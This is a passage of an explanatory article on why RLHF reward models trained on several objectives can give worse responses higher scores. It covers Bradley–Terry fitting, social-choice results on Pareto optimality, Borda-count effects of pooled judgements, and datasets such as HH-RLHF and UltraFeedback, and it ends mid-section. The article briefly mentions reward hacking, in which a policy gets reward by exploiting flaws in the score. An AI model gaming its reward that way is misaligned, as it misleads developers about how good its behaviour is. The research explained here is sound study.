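# Why reward models trained on several objectives can prefer worse responses: statistical artefacts in preference data

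## How a reward model learns from comparisons on several objectives

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. Developers of large language models use the reward as a stand-in for human judgement. People compare a limited set of responses, and developers train the reward model on these comparisons so that it can score responses nobody has compared. They then train a language model to produce responses that score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

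People who compare responses usually want an answer to meet several objectives, such as being helpful, honest and harmless. A single score has to cover all of them, and the reward model that best fits the comparisons sometimes gives a worse response the higher score, even though no system has tried to exploit that score. Researchers say that the model "prefers" the worse response, meaning only that it gives that response the higher score. Proposed explanations include the formula that developers minimise in training, the pooling of judgements that people made on different grounds, and confounding, in which an underlying factor makes an incidental property look like quality. An opposing view is that labels on several objectives mostly make reward models better.

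### From prompt to policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, divides training into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on example answers. But good examples are expensive, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have one correct answer to copy. Developers then collect comparisons, because judging two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. Each comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred response.

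In the survey's running example, a user asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older and smaller model, answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions change, and suggests checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer, which is more accurate, more open about its limits, and much longer, but the label does not record which of these differences led to the choice. Being preferred also does not make an answer correct. As Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the chosen response only has to beat the alternative, and both may be wrong.

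In the second stage, developers fit the reward model to many such comparisons. In the third, they train the language model, now called the policy. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. A policy can also learn to get reward by exploiting flaws in the score, a separate problem called reward hacking.

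Learned reward models are no longer the only source of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two others. One is automatic checks, used mostly for mathematics and code. The other is written rubrics, where a language model grades a response on explicit criteria and a formula combines the grades into one number. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), automatic checks are reliable but need an outcome a program can verify, while preference-based reward models apply almost anywhere but can be opaque. Developers therefore combine them. Lambert gives the example of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose last training stage used verifiable rewards for reasoning problems and preference reward models for general behaviour. Learned reward models remain best suited to open-ended requests, where nobody can write an answer key and objectives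 are most likely to conflict.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

To get from labels to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, with "playing strengths" as its scores, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952. If responses A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the model sets

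P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B).

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and the probability climbs towards 1 as A's lead grows. Put differently, the log-odds that A wins are equal to the difference between the rewards. Training looks for the rewards that make the observed labels most probable, which amounts to minimising the Bradley–Terry loss. For a comparison that A won, the loss is

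log(1 + e^(−d)).

The loss on a pair is close to zero when the reward model already gives the preferred response, A, a much higher reward. When the model gives the other response a higher reward, the loss grows roughly in proportion to the gap between the two rewards.

Suppose annotators compare A and B 100 times and choose A 75 times. If d is A's reward minus B's, the total loss is 75 × log(1 + e^(−d)) + 25 × log(1 + e^d). Setting its derivative to zero gives 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) = 0.75, so e^d = 3 and d = log 3, about 1.10. At that gap the average loss per comparison is 0.56. With no gap it would be 0.69. With a gap of 3 it would be 0.80, because that gap implies A wins 95% of the time, and the 25 comparisons B won then add heavily to the loss. If A had won all 100 comparisons, no finite gap would minimise the loss, because the loss would keep shrinking as the gap widened.

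The fit depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change it. The reward gap measures how consistently people choose A, not how much better A is. So a trivial improvement that everybody notices produces a larger gap than a major improvement that a quarter of the annotators miss.

The formula also forces all responses into one consistent order. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses rock, paper, scissors to show that no set of scores can reproduce a cycle of preferences. Combining several objectives can easily create such a cycle. Suppose helpfulness ranks three responses A, B, C, honesty ranks them B, C, A, and harmlessness ranks them C, A, B. With one vote per objective, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same reward. Lambert's *Lecture 2*,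 from a course on RLHF, describes the model as a useful approximation.

### Embeddings and linear rewards

A reward model cannot store a separate score for every possible text, so it computes rewards from an embedding, a long list of numbers that its underlying language model produces from the prompt and response. Liu and colleagues give typical lengths of 768 numbers for the small version of GPT-2 and 8,192 for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA. To build a reward model, developers take a language model and replace its final layer, which predicts words, with one that outputs a single number.

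In the simplest case this number is a linear reward, a weighted sum of the entries in the embedding. For example, an invented embedding might have only two entries, one that tracks accuracy, with weight 2, and one that tracks warmth, with weight 0.5. A response at (0.9, 0.2) then scores 1.9, and a warmer but less accurate response at (0.6, 1.0) scores 1.7. The entries in real embeddings don't match separate qualities this neatly, but the reward is calculated the same way. Fitting the weights with the Bradley–Terry loss is logistic regression on the differences between embeddings.

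In the hand calculation, the pair had its own gap, so the fit could match the 75% exactly. A reward model uses the same weights for every response, so a comparison between two recipes also shifts the scores of medical advice. This lets the model score new responses, but it also means that the gap that suits one pair may be impossible to combine with the gaps that suit the others. The best overall fit is then a compromise that can leave some pairs in the wrong order.

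Theorists often study linear rewards on a fixed embedding because these are easier to prove results about. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, use this setup and treat each objective as a voter with its own direction in the embedding. Both the linear reward and the treatment of objectives as voters are simplifications. In practice, developers usually train the whole network, so the embedding changes along with the weights, and results about linear rewards may not apply.

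### How several objectives enter the data

The most direct way to cover two objectives is to collect a set of comparisons for each and train on the mixture. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic built its HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless") dataset this way. For the helpful part, crowdworkers asked a model for assistance and picked the more helpful and honest of two responses at each turn. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) and picked the more harmful response, so training treats the other one as preferred. The first round was nearly balanced, with 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 from red-teaming. Later rounds added 74,000 on helpfulness and only 2,000 on harm, so helpfulness makes up about 73% of the total.

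Bai and colleagues let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and the workers' choices matched those of Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. The interface recorded how strong each preference was, but the team used this only to drop the weakest ones and gave every remaining comparison equal weight. The two objectives conflict in these data, since reward models trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other. Reward gaps predicted actual win rates very well when models were trained on helpfulness alone, but when models were trained on both objectives, the gaps slightly underestimated how often the higher-scoring response won.

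Another approach keeps the objectives separate until the end. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes NVIDIA's dataset of the same name, which has 10,681 prompts with two responses each. At least three annotators rated every response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The team's reward model predicts the five ratings directly, without the Bradley–Terry loss, and a fixed formula combines three of them into one score: 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. The team chose these weights because they best separated chosen from rejected responses on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. That is a practical reason, but it does little to show that coherence is worth a little over half as much as correctness. How the weight is split between helpfulness and correctness may matter little here, because the two ratings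 have a correlation of 0.94. This high correlation also means that the dataset contains few cases that could show how to trade one for the other.

The UltraFeedback dataset replaces the human annotators with GPT-4. To build it, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 instructions and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, respond to each. GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It also wrote a separate critique of each response with an overall score. The team averaged the four objective scores to get one reward, which means that high scores on some objectives can offset a low score on another. Suppose one response scores 5 for instruction-following, 5 for helpfulness, 4 for honesty and 2 for truthfulness, and a rival scores 4, 4, 3 and 4. The averages are 4.0 and 3.75, so the less truthful response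 gets the higher reward.

Developers can also skip the separate ratings and ask for one overall verdict, in which case annotators weigh the objectives without recording how. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) released verdicts of this kind for the HelpSteer2 responses. After rating both responses, annotators had to name the better one and say by how much, with no option for a tie. The team discarded pairs on which annotators disagreed too much or their verdicts balanced out, leaving 7,118. Before the team removed the balanced pairs, the verdicts correlated strongly (0.90) with the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently leaned towards one of them in 45.5% of cases. The team takes this as a sign that direct comparison picks up finer differences than a five-point scale. Annotators could equally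 have been responding to another objective, and the verdicts alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists many things that influence such a number, including honesty, tone, length, the annotator's culture and the design of the interface. The formats also overlap. Workers on the helpful half of HH-RLHF had to pick the "more helpful and honest" response, so their choices combine two objectives even though the dataset has separate parts for separate objectives.

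### What counts as worse, and what counts as an artefact

Whether a reward model has made a mistake depends on what "worse" means, and researchers use the word in at least three senses. In the strictest sense, a response is worse if it is dominated, meaning that another response is better on every objective, so no weighting of the objectives can justify preferring it. Hollender and Kraiczy give the example of a response that is less helpful and more toxic than another but still receives the higher reward. Pareto optimality requires that a response better on every objective always receive the higher reward.

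More often, "worse" means lower average quality across the objectives, which depends on how they are weighted. In the invented UltraFeedback pair, equal weights favour the less truthful response. Counting truthfulness twice reverses the order, giving that response an average of 3.6 and the other 3.8. A ranking that is wrong under one set of weights can be right under another, so a claim that a reward model prefers worse responses means little without the weights.

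Finally, a response can be worse in the sense that careful judges reject it, whatever the original annotators chose. In an example from Bai and colleagues, a user asks how US presidential elections work. One response admits to not knowing and suggests a Google search. The other gives a fluent explanation, supposedly from a government website, that puts the number of electors at 270 and the votes needed to win at 250 (the real figures are 538 and 270). The test labels the honest answer as better, but the reward models strongly preferred the fluent one. The fluent answer at least attempts the task, so it is not dominated. It is worse only to a judge who checks the facts, and Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to check much. The workers often preferred responses with broken links.

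A statistical artefact, in any of these senses, is a ranking error in the reward model that best fits the data, present before any policy is trained against its score. Which model fits best depends on the comparisons, the loss and the kinds of reward function that training can choose from, and an artefact can come from any of these. Stopping training too early may also cause ranking errors. More training would fix those errors but not an artefact, because even the best-fitting model contains it.

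The definition can be hard to apply to a trained model. Anthropic's researchers wrote the misleading election answer themselves, so it was not reward hacking, where a policy finds such a response by optimising for reward. But Bai and colleagues suspect that the answer was unlike anything in the training comparisons, all of which came from language models. If so, the data provided little evidence about how to score such a response, and another reward model that fit the data equally well might have ranked the pair correctly. The broken links are a clearer case. Where most workers preferred responses containing them, a reward model that reproduces the workers' choices will give the higher score to the response a careful judge would reject.

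## First explanation: the training loss can overrule a verdict on which all objectives agree

In the broken-links case, the labels favoured the worse response, but a reward model can also misrank a pair when every label on it is correct. If helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness all rank response A above response B, the best-fitting reward model may still give B the higher reward. This is because training minimises the total loss over all comparisons, and a small increase in loss on one pair can allow a larger decrease on others.

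### Objectives as voters

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved that this can happen in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, using social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. In their model, each response is a fixed point in an embedding, and each voter ranks the responses by a linear reward with its own weights. One can picture those weights as an arrow, with the voter ranking a response higher the further it lies in the arrow's direction. Training then fits a single linear reward to all the voters' comparisons.

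The voters are people for Ge and colleagues and objectives for Hollender and Kraiczy. The mathematics is the same, but unanimity is more plausible among objectives, because three objectives can easily agree on a pair while hundreds of annotators rarely will. Giving each objective a single direction draws on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that language models represent many high-level concepts as directions. Hollender and Kraiczy call this a useful first-order approximation.

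Ge and colleagues check the fitted reward against two requirements. The first is Pareto optimality, which here means respecting every unanimous verdict. The second is pairwise majority consistency, which means that if some ranking agrees with the majority of voters on every pair, and a linear reward can produce that ranking, the fitted reward must produce it.

Their theorem is that minimising the Bradley–Terry loss guarantees neither. The same goes for a broad class of other losses. Two conditions define the class:

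- The loss can fall below its value at a tie, so separating two responses can pay off.
- The loss is either strictly convex (its slope always increases) or convex and never smaller for a worse mistake.

Hinge loss and exponential loss, two common alternatives, both belong to this class. For every loss in the class, there is some set of responses and voters on which the best fit breaks both requirements. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens with real data. It holds even when every voter ranks every response, so collecting more labels on the same responses won't necessarily help.

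### What the fit gains by getting a pair wrong

Hollender and Kraiczy show the mechanism with three responses and a single voter, so there is no disagreement. They require the reward's weight vector to have length 1. The voter is (0.5, 1), and the responses are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.1, 0.1). The voter scores a at 0.5, c at 0.05 and b at 0, so the correct order is a, c, b.

The weight vector of length 1 with the lowest Bradley–Terry loss is about (0.998, 0.055). It scores a at 0.998, b at 0 and c at −0.094. So c scores below b, although the only voter prefers c to b and every label is correct.

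The obvious alternative is to use the voter's own weights, shrunk to length 1, which gives (0.447, 0.894). These weights rank everything correctly, but their total loss is higher:

| Comparison, winner first | Distance between responses | Loss with the voter's own direction | Loss with the best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| a over c | 1.10 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| c over b | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
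| Total | | 1.68 | 1.34 |

Turning the weights towards a reduces the loss by 0.40 on the two comparisons that involve a, and increases it by only 0.07 on the comparison between c and b.

That last comparison has so little influence because c and b lie close together. The Bradley–Terry loss falls as the reward gap in the right direction grows, but when the weights have length 1, that gap can't exceed the distance between the two responses. This distance, which is 1 for a and b but only 0.14 for c and b, is also the most that ranking a pair backwards can add to the loss.

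Frequency matters in the same way. If the data contained the comparison between c and b seven times, the best fit would still put c below b, but with eight copies it would put c above b. Neither distance nor frequency has much to do with how important a comparison is. Two responses can be close together in an embedding and still differ in a way people care about a lot.

Allowing weight vectors longer than about 4.3 also corrects the order. With no limit on length, the fit could multiply the voter's own weights by 100, which would give rewards of 50 for a, 5 for c and 0 for b, and a total loss of almost zero.

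### Why disagreement acts like a limit

Developers don't usually fix the length of the weight vector, but according to Hollender and Kraiczy, disagreement between objectives can have a similar effect. On a disputed pair, such as the earlier one that split 75 to 25, the loss is lowest at a finite gap. If all the voters agreed on every pair, training could widen all the gaps until even the smallest comparison came out clearly right. With disputed pairs, widening the gaps soon raises the loss. If the disputed pairs together cover every direction in the embedding, no part of the weight vector can grow freely. Its length is then limited, and comparisons that are common or cover long distances have the most influence over its direction.

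The counterexample in Ge and colleagues' proof starts with three responses, a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0), and two voters who rank them in opposite orders. In the version here, the voter (1, 1) has three quarters of the weight and ranks them a, b, c. The voter (−1, 0) has one quarter and ranks them c, b, a. The two voters could represent helpfulness, counted three times, and harmlessness, counted once.

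If developers could choose the three rewards freely, rewards of 1.51 for a, 0.76 for b and 0 for c would give the lowest loss. These are evenly spaced, as are the first coordinates of the three responses (2, 1 and 0), so the best linear reward has weights of about (0.76, 0). It gives no weight to the second coordinate, although the voter with most of the influence values both coordinates equally.

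The next step adds a near-copy of each response. The copies of a and b shift slightly to the left, to a′ = (1.99, 1) and b′ = (0.99, 1). The copy of c moves a little to the left and twice as far up, to c′ = (−0.01, 0.02).

| Response | Voter (1, 1) | Voter (−1, 0) | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3.00 | −2.00 | 1.51 |
| a′ | 2.99 | −1.99 | 1.51 |
| b | 2.00 | −1.00 | 0.77 |
| b′ | 1.99 | −0.99 | 0.76 |
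| c′ | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.007 |
| c | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.000 |

Both voters prefer c′ to c, and they disagree on all 14 other pairs. Each of the original disputes now appears in four almost identical versions, while the comparison they agree on appears once, and c and c′ are only 0.02 apart. The best weights therefore move only slightly, to about (0.74, 0.02), and give c′ a lower reward than c. This also breaks pairwise majority consistency, because the voter (1, 1) forms a majority alone, so the reward should have reproduced that voter's ranking, including c′ above c.

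Ge and colleagues prove the general result by moving the copies ever closer to the originals, so the best weights approach those for the first three responses. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out that one vector in the published proof has the wrong value, and that correcting it is enough to establish the theorem. The numbers above don't depend on that vector.

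A reversal of 0.007 between two nearly identical responses would hardly matter in itself, but the same weights also score responses that nobody compared, and there the error can be much larger. Suppose a new response differs from c by (−1, 2). Both voters score it one point higher than c. The fitted reward scores it 0.70 lower, which implies that it would win only about one comparison in three, when it would actually win all of them.

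### Does a more expressive reward model remove the error?

One objection is that real reward models are not linear. A model that can represent more complicated rewards might not need to sacrifice a comparison on which all objectives agree.

In the extreme case this is correct. Ge and colleagues note that earlier work had already shown that the Bradley–Terry loss satisfies Pareto optimality when rewards are unrestricted, meaning that each response can have whatever reward fits best. The reasoning is short if the data compare every pair equally often. At the best fit, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If every voter prefers A to B, then A beats any third response at least as often as B does, and A also wins all their direct comparisons. So A has more wins in total, and only a higher reward can give it more predicted wins. (Ranking responses by their total wins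 is a classical voting rule, the Borda count.)

A linear reward has one balance condition for each dimension of the embedding, however many responses there are, so it doesn't balance each response's wins separately. With only two conditions in the six-response example, individual responses can end up with too many or too few predicted wins. Nasipuri and colleagues show that a linear reward can produce any ranking if the responses outnumber the embedding's dimensions by at most one and don't line up in some special way. For an embedding with 8,192 dimensions, that guarantee covers at most 8,193 responses, but UltraFeedback alone has about 256,000.

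Real reward models fall between these extremes, and Hollender and Kraiczy studied two intermediate cases. One replaces the linear reward with a polynomial, which can include squares, products and higher powers of the numbers in the embedding. They prove that Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency can still fail, whatever polynomial degree is fixed in advance. The result holds for the Bradley–Terry loss, even with a two-dimensional embedding and only three voters, two of whom value only the first coordinate and one only the second.

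Hollender and Kraiczy's proof uses an agreed pair of responses, one at (0, 0) and the other slightly up and to the right, so that it is better on both coordinates. The remaining responses lie on parallel lines with slope −2. Along such a line, a reward that rises with the first coordinate and a reward that falls with the second can order the responses identically. The positions are chosen so that, when the agreed pair coincides, the single best polynomial is −x − y. This reward falls whenever either coordinate rises, even though the voters value both. When the two responses move slightly apart, the best polynomial hardly changes, so the response that is better on both coordinates gets the lower reward.

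The other case is a neural network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, for any fixed width of two or more units, Pareto optimality can fail when the network's parameters must stay within some finite bound. Such a network divides the embedding into a limited number of regions and is linear within each. The proof uses enough responses that at least three must share a region. The rewards of three responses that don't lie on a line determine the reward throughout their region, so the network can't adjust the rewards of the agreed pair independently.

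Both proofs fix the model first and then build a dataset on which it fails. The dataset has to grow with the model. The polynomial construction uses 8 responses for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10, and the network construction uses 27 responses for width 2 and 1,683 for width 10. Developers instead start with a dataset and can choose a larger model. For any finite set of distinct responses, a polynomial of high enough degree can give each one the reward that fits best. Extra capacity can therefore remove the error on a given set of training responses, but no model of fixed size can avoid it on every possible dataset.

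Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture, without proof, that the result extends to deeper networks on a frozen embedding, and then to transformers of fixed architecture, the kind of network used in today's language models. If true, this would mean only that for each such transformer some dataset produces the failure, and that dataset might be very large and very strange. Large reward models can probably fit the agreed comparisons in their training data much better than these small examples suggest. The argument for unrestricted rewards covers only responses that appear in the comparisons, so it doesn't establish how these models rank responses outside their training data.

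### Preferences that no score can match

Greater capacity also has no effect on a different problem, the cycles of preference described earlier. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, separate the two. They start from the excess loss, which is how much worse a reward model does than an ideal predictor that knows the true win rate of every pair. They prove that it splits exactly into two parts:

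excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

Embedding loss comes from responses that the embedding does not distinguish. The reward model has to treat them as one response, so it loses the differences between them. Agreement cost comes from win rates that no single set of rewards can fit, even after such responses are merged. Dong and colleagues measure both with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

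Their example has three responses, y₁ = (1, 0), y₂ = (0, 1) and y₃ = (1, 1). Each beats the next with probability 2/3, and y₃ beats y₁ with the same probability, forming a cycle. If the embedding keeps only the first number, y₁ and y₃ become identical and must get the same reward. This implies that y₁ beats y₃ half the time, but the true rate is one third. If the embedding keeps both numbers, it separates all three responses, but no choice of rewards can match all three win rates. To match them, the gaps between rewards would have to equal the log-odds of the win rates. The gaps around any cycle add up to zero, while these log-odds add up to 3 log 2, about 2.08.

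In this example, the richer embedding leaves the total excess loss unchanged at 0.057 per comparison, because the best prediction is 50% for every pair with either embedding. The excess is all embedding loss when the embedding has one number, and all agreement cost when it has two.

Dong and colleagues then measured the two parts on synthetic data and three real datasets of human preferences: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (comparisons of chatbots' answers in multi-turn conversations). They embedded each item with a small pretrained language model and varied the number of dimensions. As the dimensions increased, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, and they conclude that the best number depends on the dataset.

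The rise in agreement cost is convincing, but the claim that a richer embedding can make the total worse is less so. Dong and colleagues' theory assumes that each larger embedding keeps every distinction the smaller one made. If so, the larger embedding permits every reward that the smaller one did, so the best possible fit cannot get worse and something else must cause the total to rise. They fitted the rewards by gradient descent, so some fits may have stopped short of the optimum.

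They also consider training the embedding and the reward together, as developers usually do, over repeated rounds in which high-reward responses become more common. This process does not guarantee that either part of the loss falls, and it settles only if the reward becomes the same for every response in the data. In their synthetic test the total excess loss rose over ten rounds. This result depends on the set of responses changing from round to round, so errors in fitting fixed data do not fully explain it.

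Agreement cost is also different from preferring a dominated response. When majority preferences form a cycle, any ranking goes against some majority. But when every voter agrees on a pair, unrestricted rewards always rank that pair correctly, even if the rest of the data contains many cycles. A richer model can therefore reduce the error that Ge and colleagues identified and still have a large agreement cost.

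### Voting rules that enforce agreement

If the loss is the problem, one option is to replace it. Ge and colleagues first tried a small change, counting each pair once, according to the majority's verdict, instead of once per voter. This restores pairwise majority consistency but not Pareto optimality. They prove that no rule using only the majority verdicts can guarantee Pareto optimality with linear rewards.

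The proof puts one response at (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and eight others around it, at 1 and −1 along each of the four axes. A majority prefers the central response to each of the others, but every linear reward ranks some outer response above it. This is because the central response's reward is one fifth of the sum of the four weights, and one of the outer responses always gets more than that. Whichever outer response it is, there is a group of five voters with exactly the same majority verdicts who all prefer the central response to it. A rule that uses only majorities cannot distinguish that group from others with the same verdicts.

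Ge and colleagues instead propose a rule called leximax Copeland subject to PO. A response's Copeland score is the number of other responses that it beats by majority. The rule fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it goes through the remaining responses from the highest Copeland score down and picks the first that some linear reward could put there while respecting all earlier placements and every unanimous verdict. The result satisfies both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency.

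Using this rule to train a reward model would be difficult, for several reasons:

- **It needs information that datasets rarely contain.** The rule requires the majority verdict on each pair, and it has to know which verdicts are unanimous. Most preference datasets compare only a few responses to the same prompt. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating the missing verdicts from samples.
- **It is slow.** Each check of whether a response can take a position means solving a linear program, a type of optimisation problem. The number of checks can grow with the square of the number of responses. For the responses in UltraFeedback, that could mean tens of billions.
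- **It can fail to produce anything.** The rule assumes that a linear reward could reproduce each voter's ranking. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that without this assumption there may be no linear reward that respects all the unanimous verdicts, and then the rule cannot fill even the first position.
- **It takes the embedding as given.** Developers train reward models by adjusting millions or billions of parameters in small steps to reduce a loss. A rule that builds a ranking one position at a time doesn't fit into that process.

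The rule's results also may not be what developers want. In the six-response example, the voter (1, 1) has three quarters of the weight and wins every majority, so the rule returns that voter's ranking exactly. It puts c′ above c, as it should, but the other voter has no influence. If the voters are helpfulness and harmlessness, the rule has avoided the dominated response by ignoring harmlessness. Hollender and Kraiczy have a similar reservation about pairwise majority consistency. With two voters, it requires the reward to switch completely from one voter to the other when the second voter's weight passes 50%, but developers might prefer a gradual compromise. Pareto optimality doesn't have this drawback, and it's hard to think of a reason to violate it on purpose.

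Nasipuri and colleagues offer a more practical method. They add a separate correction to each response's linear reward and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies all the unanimous verdicts and as many majority verdicts as cycles allow. This problem always has a solution. But a new response has no correction, so they also developed a version that penalises pairs that the linear reward alone gets wrong.

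They tested it on data from the Habermas Machine project, in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. On samples of 500 questions, with 768-dimensional embeddings, a linear reward fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss reversed 2.24% of the pairs on which all five people agreed, compared with 0.44% for their method. Both used linear rewards on the same embedding, so the embedding cannot account for most of the Bradley–Terry errors. The loss is the likely cause, although incomplete optimisation could have contributed. The gap was much wider for pairs decided by a non-unanimous majority, at 22.71% against 1.72%. That difference is harder to interpret, because the Bradley–Terry loss accounts for the size of each majority and may reverse a narrow one to fit a wide one.

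This is evidence that the error occurs outside constructed examples, at a low but measurable rate. The evidence is limited because the voters were people rather than objectives and the rewards were linear. The percentages also describe the same pairs that the method used for fitting, so they don't show how either reward would rank new statements. Halpern (2026) warns in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a reward model can satisfy requirements like these and still produce a policy that does not, so fixing the reward model may not be enough.

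## Second explanation: pooling judgements made on different grounds

The errors in the previous section arose because the reward model couldn't give every response the reward that fitted best. Now suppose the reward model is fully flexible, labels are unlimited, and every annotator applies the assigned standard without a mistake. If the data compare every pair equally often, a dominated response can no longer receive a higher reward than the response that dominates it, but a response of lower average quality can still receive a higher reward than a better one. This can happen because a label records which response won but not which standard the annotator applied.

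*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the missing information hidden context. This is anything that affects a judgement but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or a lapse of attention. When developers train one reward model on both halves of HH-RLHF, the objective behind each label is hidden context too.

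The paper's opening example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Because these users provide more labels than poorer students do, RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. Poorer students then miss information they may need to afford college, while the majority avoid only a small annoyance.

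### The Borda theorem

In the formal version, each comparison has a random context, and a response's quality can differ from one context to another. The annotator picks whichever response is better in that context, or tosses a coin if they tie. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that minimising the Bradley–Terry loss then ranks responses by Borda count, their average share of wins:

r(A) > r(B) exactly when Borda(A) > Borda(B).

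The theorem follows from the balance between predicted and actual wins described earlier. It assumes that data are unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and rewards are unrestricted. Ge and colleagues note that a linear reward cannot implement Borda count, so the theorem describes the ranking that a very flexible reward model approaches.

Response A's Borda count can also be written as its average percentile, meaning the share of all responses that A beats in each context, averaged over contexts. Average quality is the same calculation with A's quality in place of its percentile. Unlike average quality, Borda count increases by almost nothing when a response that already beats nearly everything in some context gets even better there, and a disastrous response loses little more than a poor one. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this can be useful because it limits the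 influence of a few people with extreme preferences.

They checked the theorem on invented responses numbered from 0 to 1, each with an average quality equal to its number. Below 0.8, quality was the same in every context. From 0.8 up, it was either double the response's number or zero, with equal probability. The fitted rewards followed Borda count closely and departed from average quality. The response numbered 0.9 has the same Borda count as the one numbered 0.4.

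### When pooling changes the order

Suppose response A is better than response B by 1 point on tone, and B is better by 5 points on accuracy. If 60% of judgements are about tone and 40% are about accuracy, A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the best-fitting reward is higher for A by log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. But B's average quality is higher by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 points. The labels would be the same even if B were better on accuracy by 500 points.

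Pooling preserves the order of responses when hidden context acts like the same random noise on each of them. More exactly, Borda count and average quality give the same ranking if each response's deviations from its own average quality are independent of the other responses' deviations and all follow one reasonably well-behaved distribution. This describes careless mistakes fairly well but differing objectives badly. For example, a full answer to a risky request may be very helpful and very harmful, while a cautious partial answer is middling on both, so the full answer's quality varies far more with the objective.

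The comparisons may not contain enough information for any algorithm to recover the right order. Suppose A's quality is always 0, and B's is 3 in half of the contexts and −1 in the other half. B is then better by 1 on average. If B's two values are instead 1 and −3, it is worse by 1 on average. B wins half its comparisons in both cases, so an algorithm given only the labels can't distinguish the two cases.

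### A third response can reverse the order

With more than two responses, even the majority's first choice can lose. Suppose 60% of judgements rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. The table gives each response's share of wins.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 |

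If the data contain only comparisons between A and B, A gets the higher reward. If C is added and all three pairs are compared equally often, the best-fitting rewards are 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. This fit implies that A would beat B 42% of the time, although the true figure is still 60%. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has an example with the same proportions, in which five people rank colours. Three like blue best, but red wins on Borda count.

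B is not obviously the worse response here. The 40% rank C between B and A, which suggests that they see a wide gap between B and A. If first, second and third place in each ranking stood for qualities of 2, 1 and 0, the averages would be 1.2 for A and 1.4 for B, as in the table. But if the 60% think A is excellent and B and C are almost equally poor, A has the higher average and the labels are the same.

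The result also depends on which other responses happen to be in the data, which is harder to defend. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, lists among Borda count's known failings that adding similar options can change the winner. Each further near-copy of C would add 1 to B's total but only 0.6 to A's, although nobody's opinion of A or B has changed.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also construct a case in which response A is better both on average and by majority, but gets a lower reward than B. A has quality 10 in 60% of contexts and 0 in the rest. B has quality 3 in 90% of contexts, including all those in which A does well, and 1 in the rest. C always has quality 2. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but beats C 90% of the time, so its win rates add up to 1.3, compared with 1.2 for A,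 and B gets the higher reward.

Annotators who understood the rule could exploit it. In the first three-response example, the 60% could make A score highest by pretending to rank B last. A would still score 1.2, C would rise to 1.0, and B would fall to 0.8.

### An experiment with helpfulness and harmlessness

Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for the effect in HH-RLHF. Reward models trained on the original labels could often infer the objective from the prompt, so the team had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data on the opposite objective. When GPT-3.5 labelled comparisons on their original objective, its labels matched the human annotators' 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the annotators.

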